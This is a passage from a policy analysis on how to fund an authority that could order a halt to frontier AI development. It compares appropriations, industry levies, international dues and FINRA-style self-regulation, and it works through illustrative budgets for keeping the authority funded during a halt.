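The levy also did not keep politics out. The SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its members. In 2025 the SEC's new chairman had the board's chair resign, and House Republicans tried to merge the board into the SEC. The board's 2026 budget, about $362 million, was roughly 9 per cent smaller than the previous year's and cut the chair's pay by about half. The levy raises only the amount the SEC approves, so the board's income depends more on the SEC than on the companies that pay the levy.

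### What reactor owners pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants and can order a reactor to shut down. Federal law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities, from the companies it regulates. Companies pay about $5 million a year for each operating reactor. They also pay by the hour for licence reviews and inspections, which FDA officials refused to charge for in 1983.

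Congress still approves the NRC's budget each year, and the fees then reimburse the Treasury, so the commission is exposed to late budgets much as the FDA is. In 2024 Congress also ordered lower hourly fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors. Their rate fell from $318 to $148 an hour in October 2025, and taxpayers cover the difference.

A more worrying change came in May 2025, when an executive order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it could recover. Once a review reaches the cap, the NRC can't bill for further hours. Suppose a cap covers 10,000 hours at $148 and the reviewers need 2,000 more to settle a safety question. The extra care costs the commission $296,000. The regulator loses this money because its decision is slow, rather than because it is adverse, as in the earlier model of a halt.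 A pause authority that charged by the hour would need a rule against such caps for tests that had found something alarming.

The NRC is also a rare example of a regulator that has had to decide whether to stop a dangerous machine. In autumn 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until mid-February. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had waited largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

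The NRC had almost no income to lose, since a temporarily shut reactor still owes its annual charge and about a hundred others were paying too, so fear for its budget can't easily explain the delay. The staff seem to have given great weight to the company's cost, which is C in the model, not B. Industry funding may encourage this attitude, but officials at a tax-funded agency might have felt the same sympathy. Protecting an authority's income would not be enough if its staff came to see a developer's lost revenue as their own problem.

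### New York's levy on AI developers

New York passed the first levy of this kind for frontier AI in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will collect safety incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments, but it will have no power to stop a model it considers dangerous.

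The levy applies to large frontier developers. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that put the act into its final form, defines these as companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but pay nothing towards the office.

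The department must assess large developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the office's operating expenses, including "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the section doesn't specify to what. The department could use revenue, computing power or the number of models, or it could divide the bill equally. Equal shares would make a company with $600 million in revenue pay as much as one with $60 billion. The amended law gives the department broad powers to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it can presumably fill this gap. Developers will then have a reason to lobby over the formula, but they would have fewer chances if the department chose one early and kept to it.

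The act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without having a current disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The department can also recover unpaid assessments, and it can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement or correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Losing the right to operate is a much more serious threat to a developer than the fine, if the state is willing to enforce it.

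A useful side effect of the definition is that a company ordered to stop training would still owe its share, at least until its revenue fell below the threshold. It would still count as a large frontier developer because of what it had already trained and what it earned the previous year. The total owed follows the office's costs, so if one company dropped out, the others would make up the difference.

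The limits on spending are less helpful, because the levy covers only the cost of administering this act, which is mainly about disclosure. If New York later wanted its own testing laboratory, legislators would have to widen the act first. The federal government may also challenge the law. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it a likely target of an executive order that directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws. A successful challenge could remove both the office's duties and its income.

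### Dues that countries pay to an international inspectorate

An international pause authority could not tax companies directly unless governments let it, so it would probably rely on dues from member states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. IAEA members approve a regular budget of more than €400 million and split the cost based mainly on the size of their economies. The United States owes about a quarter.

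Governments often pay late. The United States usually pays towards the end of the calendar year because of its budget timetable. If a quarter of the budget is missing, the agency is short of three months' spending, and its working capital fund of about €15 million would last about two weeks. Managers therefore have to delay purchases and hiring until the money arrives, even if every country eventually pays in full.

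The penalty for not paying is weak. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years, unless the other members decide that the failure to pay was beyond its control. A large country can therefore withhold money for a long time before it loses anything. The United States suspended its participation and payments in 1982 after the agency's annual conference rejected Israel's credentials, a dispute unrelated to nuclear inspections. It resumed both the next year, once it had assurances about Israel's membership.

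Members have also kept the regular budget tight, and the agency fills some of the gap with voluntary contributions. These paid for much of its extra inspection work in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. Donors can choose which projects to support, so an inspectorate may have money for work that interests rich governments and little for the rest.

Besides using money, a state can put pressure on the agency by refusing particular inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. The inspected country therefore has some say in who assesses it, which American developers would not have under a national authority that assigned its own staff.

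These problems would be worse for AI. The United States would probably pay the largest share, and it is also home to most of the leading developers, so an order to halt would fall most heavily on the main payer's own industry. Members could reduce the danger by paying a year in advance into a reserve that no single state could withdraw, but they would have to agree to that before any dispute arose.

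### The four arrangements compared

| Funding question | Yearly appropriation | Standing public money | Levy fixed by law | International dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | A public body, such as the Federal Reserve | The regulated companies, or others who benefit from oversight | Member states |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency, though states can refuse inspectors |
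| Who sets and renews the amount? | Congress, each year | The agency's head, up to a legal cap | A supervisor or legislature sets the total, and a formula divides it | Member states jointly |
| What may the money buy? | Whatever Congress specifies | Any of the agency's legal duties | Usually only the cost of running the scheme | An agreed programme, plus projects that donors choose |
| Does income fall after an adverse decision? | Not at once, but Congress can cut the next budget | Not at once, but the head can stop requesting money | Not while companies still owe it, but they can lobby for a lower rate | A state can pay late or withhold its dues |

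The second row assumes that the agency does its own inspections. Money from any of the four sources could pay for outside testers instead, but the source would not stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

### Which source suits which threat

If the main danger is that Congress will underfund the authority or pass its budget late, a levy is the better choice, provided that the authority can collect and spend it without a yearly vote. The FDA and the NRC both charge fees but lack that freedom, and the fees give them little protection. For a permanent levy, the law would have to set the formula and the permitted uses. The levy should not have an expiry date, because renewal would give developers a chance to bargain, as drug companies do every five years.

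If the main danger is deference to developers, tax money is somewhat safer, because the regulator's staff wouldn't think of developers as customers, as the Office of Thrift Supervision seems to have thought of savings banks. This advantage is limited because developers can lobby the legislators who vote the money, and because a compulsory levy gives a company little leverage if it can't leave, withhold payment or negotiate the amount. A levy is riskiest when the industry has only three or four payers and their managers meet the authority's staff every week, which is roughly the situation in frontier AI today.

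Neither funding source protects against a president who does not want the authority to act. Since Slaughter, that president can very likely replace the authority's leaders, and experience at both the CFPB and CAISI suggests that new leaders can do more damage than a smaller budget. The available defences are decision-making rules, such as requiring the authority to publish the testers' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting them. A state authority would be outside the president's control, but it could inspect only what happens within that state's reach, and federal law could override it.

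### What mixed funding cures

Many agencies combine taxes and industry money, hoping that each will make up for the other's faults. Suppose a pause authority needs $100 million a year and each funding source has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. With one source, the authority has a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole budget. With two sources of $50 million that fail independently, that chance drops to 1 per cent, but the authority also has an 18 per cent chance of losing exactly half. It would face shortfalls more often, though most would be smaller. Mixed funding therefore helps only if the authority can do its essential work on half its budget.

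Triggers like the FDA's cancel this benefit, because the levy stops if the appropriation fails. The regulator then has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything again, and a further 9 per cent chance of losing only the levy. A gentler rule could still protect the public share by reducing the levy in proportion to any cut in the appropriation.

The two sources may also fail together, in which case the 1 per cent figure is far too optimistic. The same Congress controls the appropriation and the law behind the levy, and a president can appoint a head of the authority who uses neither. A reserve that the authority already holds is more dependable than a second promise of money from the same politicians, but it won't help if the head refuses to spend it.

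Mixing public money with a levy doesn't remove the influence of the industry's share either. If developers' money could pay only for testing before release, enforcement could shrink, as the FDA's work outside drug review did. Putting both sources into one fund would prevent this if the law let the authority spend the money on any of its duties. The levy could then pay for lawyers to defend a halt as well as for testing.

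## Keeping the authority funded when it orders a halt

An industry levy can fund the defence of a halt only if the money keeps coming in while the halt lasts. Most regulators can rely on this because they usually act against one company at a time while the others keep paying. A pause authority might have to halt the work of all its few payers at once, just when inspections and court cases were raising its costs.

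### An illustrative budget

Consider an imaginary authority that spends $400 million a year:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 200 technical staff at $1 million each | $200 million |
| 300 other staff at $250,000 each | $75 million |
| Testing and security | $125 million |
| Total | $400 million |

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer, and the technical salary here follows that figure. The other figures are round guesses.

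Four developers supply the money. Developer A pays 40 per cent ($160 million), B 30 per cent ($120 million), C 20 per cent ($80 million) and D 10 per cent ($40 million). In January the authority orders all four to stop training and releasing models for nine months, though they may keep selling access to models already on the market.

Companies of this size could easily afford the bill. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. If Anthropic were developer A, a year's payment would be about 0.13 per cent of that. At least in the first months of a halt, a missed payment would more likely be an attempt to pressure the authority than a sign of hardship.

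### How four kinds of charge hold up

Suppose first that the authority charges $20 million for each model release, and that developers normally release 20 models a year, evenly spaced. The halt prevents 15 of these releases, so the authority's income falls from $400 million to $100 million. That would pay the 300 general staff and 25 of the 200 technical staff, with nothing left for testing. In the earlier model of the decision to halt, B (the budget lost by halting) would be $300 million. Developers might pay some of the fees later, when they release the delayed models, but this would give the authority a reason to end the halt early.

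A levy on developers' current spending on computing power would lose less revenue during a halt. If half of that spending is for training and the halt stops three-quarters of the training, revenue falls by $150 million to $250 million, which still wouldn't cover the authority's $275 million payroll.

This calculation assumes that developers stop paying for computing power when they stop training, which may be wrong. Tully reports that Anthropic has seven contracts for computing capacity, worth $630 billion in total, and that 70 per cent of them by value can't be cancelled. The company must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it, so a levy on contract payments might hardly fall during a halt. But a developer could let short-term deals lapse. According to Sacra, Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of higher-priced short-term computing. A law using this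 base should therefore charge what a company owes its suppliers rather than the computing power it uses, since use would fall as soon as training stopped.

A levy on last year's revenue still brings in the full $400 million in the year of the halt. If the halt cut every developer's revenue by a quarter, a fixed-rate levy would raise only $300 million the next year, when the authority might still be checking repairs. A board that looked two years ahead would expect this shortfall.

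Revenue can also grow too fast for a fixed rate. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If the whole industry grew like that, a rate that raised $400 million one year would raise more than $5 billion the next. The legislature would have to keep changing the rate, and developers could bargain over each change.

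The last design avoids this by fixing the total in law and using last year's revenue only to divide it among the developers. If all four developers shrink by the same proportion, nobody's bill changes. If only A's revenue halves, A's share falls to 25 per cent and B's bill rises from $120 million to $150 million, but the authority still receives $400 million. The authority receives less only if a company can't or won't pay. If A withholds its payments for 18 months, the authority is short $240 million, which is a sensible first target for a reserve.

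| Basis of the charge | Income in the year of the halt | When income falls |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million per release | $100 million | At once |
| Current spending on computing power | $250 million, or more if contracts can't be cancelled | At once |
| Last year's revenue, at a fixed rate | $400 million | The following year |
| Fixed total, divided by last year's revenue | $400 million if everyone pays | When a company doesn't pay |

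The fixed total is the best of the four, but it still requires a definition of revenue. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would charge it for business unrelated to frontier AI, while a levy on AI revenue alone would tempt it to book AI sales elsewhere. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the law would also have to specify which company counts those sales.

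### Charging compute providers instead of developers

Thomas would instead charge compute providers, the companies that rent out data-centre capacity, to fund a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. The providers would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set upper and lower limits on the charge, as a percentage of spending on computing power, to prevent both underfunding and unchecked growth.

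Thomas argues that this would make everyone who uses American data centres contribute, including those running foreign models or models that anyone can download, and would reduce any single developer's influence over the budget. It would also reduce the income lost during a halt. Suppose the four developers account for half of all spending on computing power, and half of their spending is for training. A nine-month halt then removes about 19 per cent of the base (half of a half, for three-quarters of the year). Income falls to $325 million, compared with $250 million if only developers pay.

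The limits on the rate need more care, because a minimum percentage does not guarantee a minimum income. Suppose that customers spend $400 billion a year on computing power and a charge of 0.1 per cent raises $400 million for the authority. If a halt reduces their spending to $325 billion, the authority needs a rate of about 0.123 per cent to raise the same amount. A lower limit of 0.08 per cent would not help, and an upper limit of 0.12 per cent would leave the authority $10 million short. It would be safer to set the minimum in dollars and let the rate rise automatically to meet it, with an upper limit at least a quarter above the normal rate.

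A harder problem is that the big providers are closely tied to the developers. Google trains frontier models and also rents out computing power. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts. A long halt could reduce these providers' sales, the value of their investments, or both.

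The authority might therefore replace four large payers with three that have much the same interests. Customers would bear the cost, as Thomas intends, but the providers would handle the money and could delay passing it on. The law could reduce this risk by treating the charge like a sales tax, so that the money belongs to the authority from the moment a customer pays it. A provider that kept the money would then be withholding the authority's funds rather than disputing its own bill.

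A company that trains models in its own data centres would also avoid the charge, because it doesn't rent the capacity. Unless the law put a value on that use, the charge would favour companies with their own hardware. More computing may go uncharged in future, since Anthropic has begun buying chips for dedicated centres that other companies operate. Providers with long fixed-price contracts might also be unable to pass the charge on unless the law let them add it to the price.

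Thomas's idea could still work despite these problems. Thousands of customers are a steadier source of money than four developers, as long as the law guarantees a dollar amount and keeps the providers from controlling the payments.

### The European fee that loss-making companies avoid

The European Union already makes large technology companies pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, the European Commission charges an annual fee for each service it has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the method. Each year the Commission estimates its costs for the next year, divides them among the services, mainly by number of users, and collects the money by 31 December, before the year in which it will spend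 it.

This resembles the fixed total, but an exception weakens it. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year, and the Commission shifts anything above that limit to companies that haven't reached their own. The Commission justifies the limit by saying it reflects what a company can afford, including when it makes a loss.

In 2023 the Commission wanted to raise €45.2 million. According to Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023), Amazon and X (formerly Twitter) were likely to pay nothing because they had made losses, even though Amazon had revenue of $514 billion in 2022. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta were to pay about €31 million between them. These figures were preliminary, but Snapchat's owner confirmed that it would pay nothing. Meta complained that a company could escape the fee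 even if it had many users or created more work for the regulator, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Meta had an interest in saying so, but its description of the rule was correct.

A limit based on profit would work even worse for frontier AI. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly lost $60.4 billion, so neither would owe anything in 2026 under the European rule.

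Such losses are a poor measure of whether a company can pay. An accounting charge made up $34 billion of Anthropic's 2025 loss. In the first nine months of 2026, the company reported a net loss of $104 billion but an operating loss of only $1.26 billion, according to Sacra. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and the increase counts as a loss. A profit limit could therefore let Anthropic avoid the levy because investors had become more optimistic about it.

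If A and C reported losses in the illustrative budget, they would owe nothing, and B and D would have to cover the whole $400 million, with B paying $300 million and D $100 million. B's share would rise from 30 to 75 per cent, and if B withheld its payments for 18 months, the authority would be short $450 million. The European limit of 0.05 per cent of profit is also far too low for this budget, because the four developers would need combined profits of at least $800 billion to raise $400 million.

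The problem may soon arise in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with new duties due by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The designation makes OpenAI liable for the fee, but if OpenAI reports another loss for 2026, the Commission cannot charge it anything in 2027, no matter how many Europeans use ChatGPT.

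### What the 2025 court rulings did to the fee

Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 fees. In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the Commission's decisions in both cases on procedural grounds, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Each company's share depended on its number of users, and the Commission had put its method of counting them in an annex to each fee decision. It should have used a delegated act, a general rule that experts from the member states see in advance and that the European Parliament or the national governments can block.

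In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use one counting method for all companies and found no error in the obligation to pay. It did not rule on TikTok's objections to the profit limit or to how the Commission shifts unpaid amounts to other companies, so those arguments could return in a later case. A pause authority could face similar challenges if its law, like New York's, required developers to pay in proportion without specifying the basis for that proportion.

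The General Court kept the annulled fee decisions in force until the Commission corrects the fault, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. TikTok had argued that annulling its fee at once would do the Commission no serious harm, but the court found that repaying TikTok and other companies with similar cases could leave the Commission without the means to supervise them. The court could have decided otherwise, so a law creating a pause authority should include the same protection instead of leaving it to judges.

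Meta, TikTok and Google had five lawsuits pending in March 2025, according to Euronews (2025). A year later there were 11, and Amazon and Zalando were among the companies suing, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Both 2025 rulings were under appeal. Yet every company had paid its share of the €54.8 million due for 2026 on time.

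A regulator can evidently survive many lawsuits if companies pay first and argue afterwards. A developer under a halt would have much more reason to withhold payment than a platform with a small yearly bill. If it could withhold payment until a court ruled, the delay might be long, since the first judgment on TikTok's fee came almost 22 months after the Commission set it. With a delay of that length, developer A could hold back about $290 million, more than the $240 million reserve.

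### Safeguards and what each one costs

The law should fix the total to be collected and divide it among developers in proportion to their revenue the previous year, using a formula set in advance. This protects the authority's income, but the shares will always be out of date. Under such a rule, Anthropic's 2026 bill would have been based on its revenue from 2025, when it was a far smaller company, and slower-growing rivals would have paid part of its share. A shrinking developer would pay too much. Correcting the shares during the year would be fairer, but it would give companies another figure to dispute.

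A reserve of $240 million would take five years to build at $48 million a year, which would add 12 per cent to every bill, or $19.2 million a year for developer A. Since the first halt might come sooner, the legislature could lend the authority the money at the start and let the levy repay it. The European fee rules stop a regulator from hoarding money, but they also stop it from building a reserve out of unspent fees. In 2025 the Commission spent €15.7 million less than planned, partly because it hired people later than expected, and it has to deduct that surplus from a later year's costs.

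The reserve covers one large payer's refusal for 18 months. If all four developers refused to pay, it would run out after about seven months, before the nine-month halt had ended. Covering an 18-month boycott by all four would take a reserve of $600 million, so at some point giving the authority stronger powers to collect the levy becomes cheaper than saving more.

Capping any one company's share of the fees would limit the damage if it refused to pay. With a 30 per cent cap, A would pay $120 million a year instead of $160 million, and 18 months of refusal would cost the authority $180 million. B is already at the cap, so if the companies had to cover the other $40 million a year, the bills of C and D would rise by a third, to about $107 million and $53 million. That would help the largest developer at the expense of the two smallest, and taxpayers might be better placed to cover the difference.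 Four companies each capped below 25 per cent couldn't cover the full budget without outside money.

The levy should renew automatically and rise with the authority's costs. If the total stayed at $400 million while costs grew by 5 per cent a year, after five years it would buy only what $313 million buys now. With automatic renewal, legislators lose a regular chance to rein in an authority that has become wasteful or overbearing. They could still review its work every few years, as long as the money doesn't stop when a review runs late.

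Interest on late payments is a weak penalty. The Commission charges the European Central Bank's refinancing rate plus 3.5 percentage points. If that came to 6 per cent, withholding $160 million for a year would cost developer A $9.6 million. Losing permission to train models would normally be a much stronger threat, but not while training is already suspended. To matter during a halt, the penalty has to affect the sale of existing models, and the authority might hesitate to cut off a popular model over a debt because that would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Fines that increase every month would be easier to use. The European rules also usefully prevent a company from saving money by withholding its accounts. If it doesn't send them in, the Commission assumes that the profit limit doesn't reduce its fee.

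Finally, the authority should not be able to spend the fines it imposes. Income that rises during a halt would give its board a financial reason to order halts and prolong them, and developers would point this out in court. For example, if the authority kept a charge of $1 million for each day that developers were under inspection, a nine-month halt would bring in about $270 million on top of its normal budget. Fines should go to the Treasury, and the authority should subtract any inspection charges from the next year's levy. Under this rule, a halt brings extra work without extra income, so the reserve has to be large enough to pay for more inspectors and lawyers as well as to replace missing payments. The authority can still collect an overdue levy, with ordinary interest, because it should already have had that money.

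## Judging the funding plans proposed for AI oversight

A fixed levy with penalties for late payment requires a law. The best-known plans of 2026 for overseeing frontier AI would instead start with voluntary contributions from developers. Their supporters usually cite FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers, as evidence that an industry can pay for its own supervision. But FINRA has legal powers, a government supervisor and thousands of payers, and the newest AI plan has none of these.

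### From Hassabis's essay to a private standards body

Demis Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July 2026, a month after export controls led Anthropic to disable its best models temporarily. Under his plan, developers would share each frontier model with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being released in the United States.

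Within a week, news emerged of a similar plan inside the government. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. It remained unclear how the regulator would be funded.

Officials then drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Jensen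 Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed it, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and no longer included a government overseer. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan, 2026).

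The Standards Authority would set rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. Its founders had not decided who would have to join or whether it would run tests itself. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably escape the first round of evaluations. The September reports mention no budget, dues formula or enforcement powers. The Standards Authority seems not to have launched by early December.

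### The case for industry money

Supporters of industry funding argue mainly that oversight needs experts whom the government can't afford. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money so that the oversight body can attract world-class staff and pay for large-scale testing. He has a point, since the 200 technical staff in the illustrative budget for a pause authority would alone cost twenty times the $10 million that Congress allotted to the federal AI testing centre for 2026.

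They also argue that a privately funded body could start quickly. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped his proposed body would be at work within months, and companies can sign a funding agreement long before Congress passes a levy. But the draft order stalled over the summer even though it did not need a vote in Congress, which weakens this argument a little.

Kahn (2026) writes in *A FINRA for AI?* that industry funding would cost taxpayers nothing, which the White House is likely to see as an advantage. But the saving would be tiny, since even a $400 million authority would cost less than 0.01 per cent of federal spending. The real advantage is political, because no legislator would have to vote for a new agency's budget.

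Hassabis's plan also won unusually broad support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised it, and so did David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes tech regulation. A voluntary body needs this support because it can't force companies to fund it. The companies may have expected lenient treatment, but they also had another reason to want settled rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had both complained that the government's restrictions on their models that summer were excessive.

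These are good reasons to use industry money, but only speed is also a reason to let companies set the amount or stop paying. A compulsory levy could pay the same salaries at no cost to taxpayers. The remaining argument, that a private board would be harder for a president to control, is about who governs the body rather than who funds it.

### How FINRA is funded and supervised

FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 brokerage firms, based on their revenue, staff and trading. Its revenue exceeds $1 billion a year. It could survive a bad year because it also has an investment portfolio, which dates back to its predecessor's sale of the Nasdaq stock market.

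FINRA keeps the fines it imposes, which in recent years have come to well under a tenth of its revenue. Its stated policy is not to rely on fines for everyday costs. That reduces but does not remove its incentive to fine firms to raise money.

Public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities move away from the public's. For example, if a board had 11 public and 10 industry members and one public member took a consulting contract from a broker, the board would lose its independent majority even though the official count would still be 11 to 10.

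The SEC, a government agency, reviews FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished. This oversight protects members from unfair treatment and gives the public some protection against a lax regulator.

FINRA does rather well on the funding questions. Membership is compulsory for most brokers, so they can't take their fees to a more lenient body. An average member pays about a three-thousandth of total fees, so expelling one hardly affects the budget. But large firms pay much more than average and might have more influence as a result.

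### Whether FINRA is lenient

Critics say FINRA is too lenient with these large firms. According to Kahn, whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said it favours the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. For example, if a firm saves $20 million a year by neglecting its controls and pays a $5 million fine every two years, it gains $35 million over each two-year period. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make neglect unprofitable.

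Under a newer rule, FINRA can label a high-risk firm "restricted", which warns investors and can force the firm to set money aside. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA gave no firm that label in the first year, although public records suggested that at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it has some commercial interest in finding misconduct. The rule also lets a firm contest the finding or cut its staff before the label applies, which could explain part of the delay but less easily explains why no firm at all was labeled.

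FINRA's enforcement record, however, suggests that it does not simply do what its members want. It expels firms and bars well over a hundred people from the industry in a typical year. In 2021 it fined the online broker Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time and about 6 per cent of the company's revenue for the previous year. But one large fine against a fairly new firm is little evidence of how FINRA treats the oldest and biggest firms.

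This evidence does not isolate the effect of member funding. The United States has no tax-funded equivalent of FINRA that examines the same brokers, and tax-funded agencies also draw complaints that their fines are too small. There are reasonable grounds to suspect that FINRA is lenient towards large firms, but much weaker grounds to blame the fees.

### What the Standards Authority would lack

The Standards Authority would call itself a self-regulator, as FINRA does, but it would lack the features that limit members' influence over FINRA. It would have three founding companies, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one could cost it a third of its income. No agency would review its decisions or approve its rules.

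Members could also ignore the Standards Authority and lose little. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, whereas an AI developer that left the Standards Authority would mainly lose some of its reputation. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" title to carry prestige, which might well keep a company in the scheme during routine testing. But if a nine-month halt would cost a developer $10 billion, membership would have to be worth more than that to keep it from leaving. Cheaper insurance or access to government contracts could make membership more valuable, but only if insurers and governments made these benefits conditional on membership.

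Three rivals that agreed to hold back their products could also face an antitrust lawsuit. In 1975 the Supreme Court exempted some restrictive practices in the securities industry, where FINRA operates, from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to supervise them. A private AI body with no government supervisor would have a weaker defence, and its lawyers might advise it never to coordinate a halt.

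The choice of leaders raises another problem. The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. 李 names Beth Barnes, the head of the testing group METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, among the possible scientific advisers, though the founders had not approached everyone on the list.

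Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, and a rule against any past connection with AI companies would exclude most of the people who can do this work. The danger is in letting the companies make the appointments. A chief executive who was appointed by three developers, and needs them to renew the appointment, is in much the same position as a rating agency that wants an issuer's next contract. An outside panel could choose from the same candidates.

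The Standards Authority could still do useful work. Standardized incident reports would help researchers compare companies, and a later pause authority could adopt its qualifications for auditors. But it might lead lawmakers to think someone is already dealing with the problem. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by setting up a new institution.

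### Keeping company money away from the safety standards

Nguyen and colleagues accept industry money but would keep it away from the most sensitive decision, which is what counts as safe. They divide oversight into three functions:

- **Safety specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- **Shared testing tools** make results comparable between evaluators. Companies would pay for these, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
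- **Evaluations** apply the specifications to particular models. Public-interest institutions would run them, for example by combining the security expertise of the research institute RAND with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

This division would address a weakness in Hassabis's plan, under which the body would at first design its tests in consultation with the developers. It would also be fairly cheap. If 30 specialists at $1 million each wrote the specifications, neutral funders would need to provide $30 million a year, which is only 7.5 per cent of the illustrative $400 million budget but three times what the federal testing centre receives. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a donor or public fund that would pay it.

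The division would still leave the companies some influence through the tools they pay for, because evaluators can only find what their tools can detect. If developers paid for tools that measured cyberattack skills well but deception badly, a strict rule against deceptive models would have little effect. The people who write the specifications would therefore need some say over which tools the companies fund.

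Companies would also make multiyear commitments that combine money with access to their models, including those they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This is the plan's best idea for a body with no legal powers, which would otherwise depend on developers' goodwill for both.

These commitments protect the budget better if they end in different years. Suppose the four developers in the illustrative budget, the largest of which pays 40 per cent, sign five-year agreements. If the agreements all end in the same year, the companies can renegotiate the whole budget together, but if each ends in a different year, at most 40 per cent is open to negotiation at once. A company could still break its agreement during a halt, so the contract should require payment in advance or a large deposit.

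Nguyen and colleagues also propose certifying a developer's safety processes and monitoring them continuously, because a test of one version becomes outdated when the model changes. This monitoring costs roughly the same whether or not anyone releases a model, so a yearly payment would suit it better than a fee per test.

### When membership should become compulsory

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objects to the voluntary start. In remarks that Kahn quotes, Bengio accepts the practical reasons for it but asks for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

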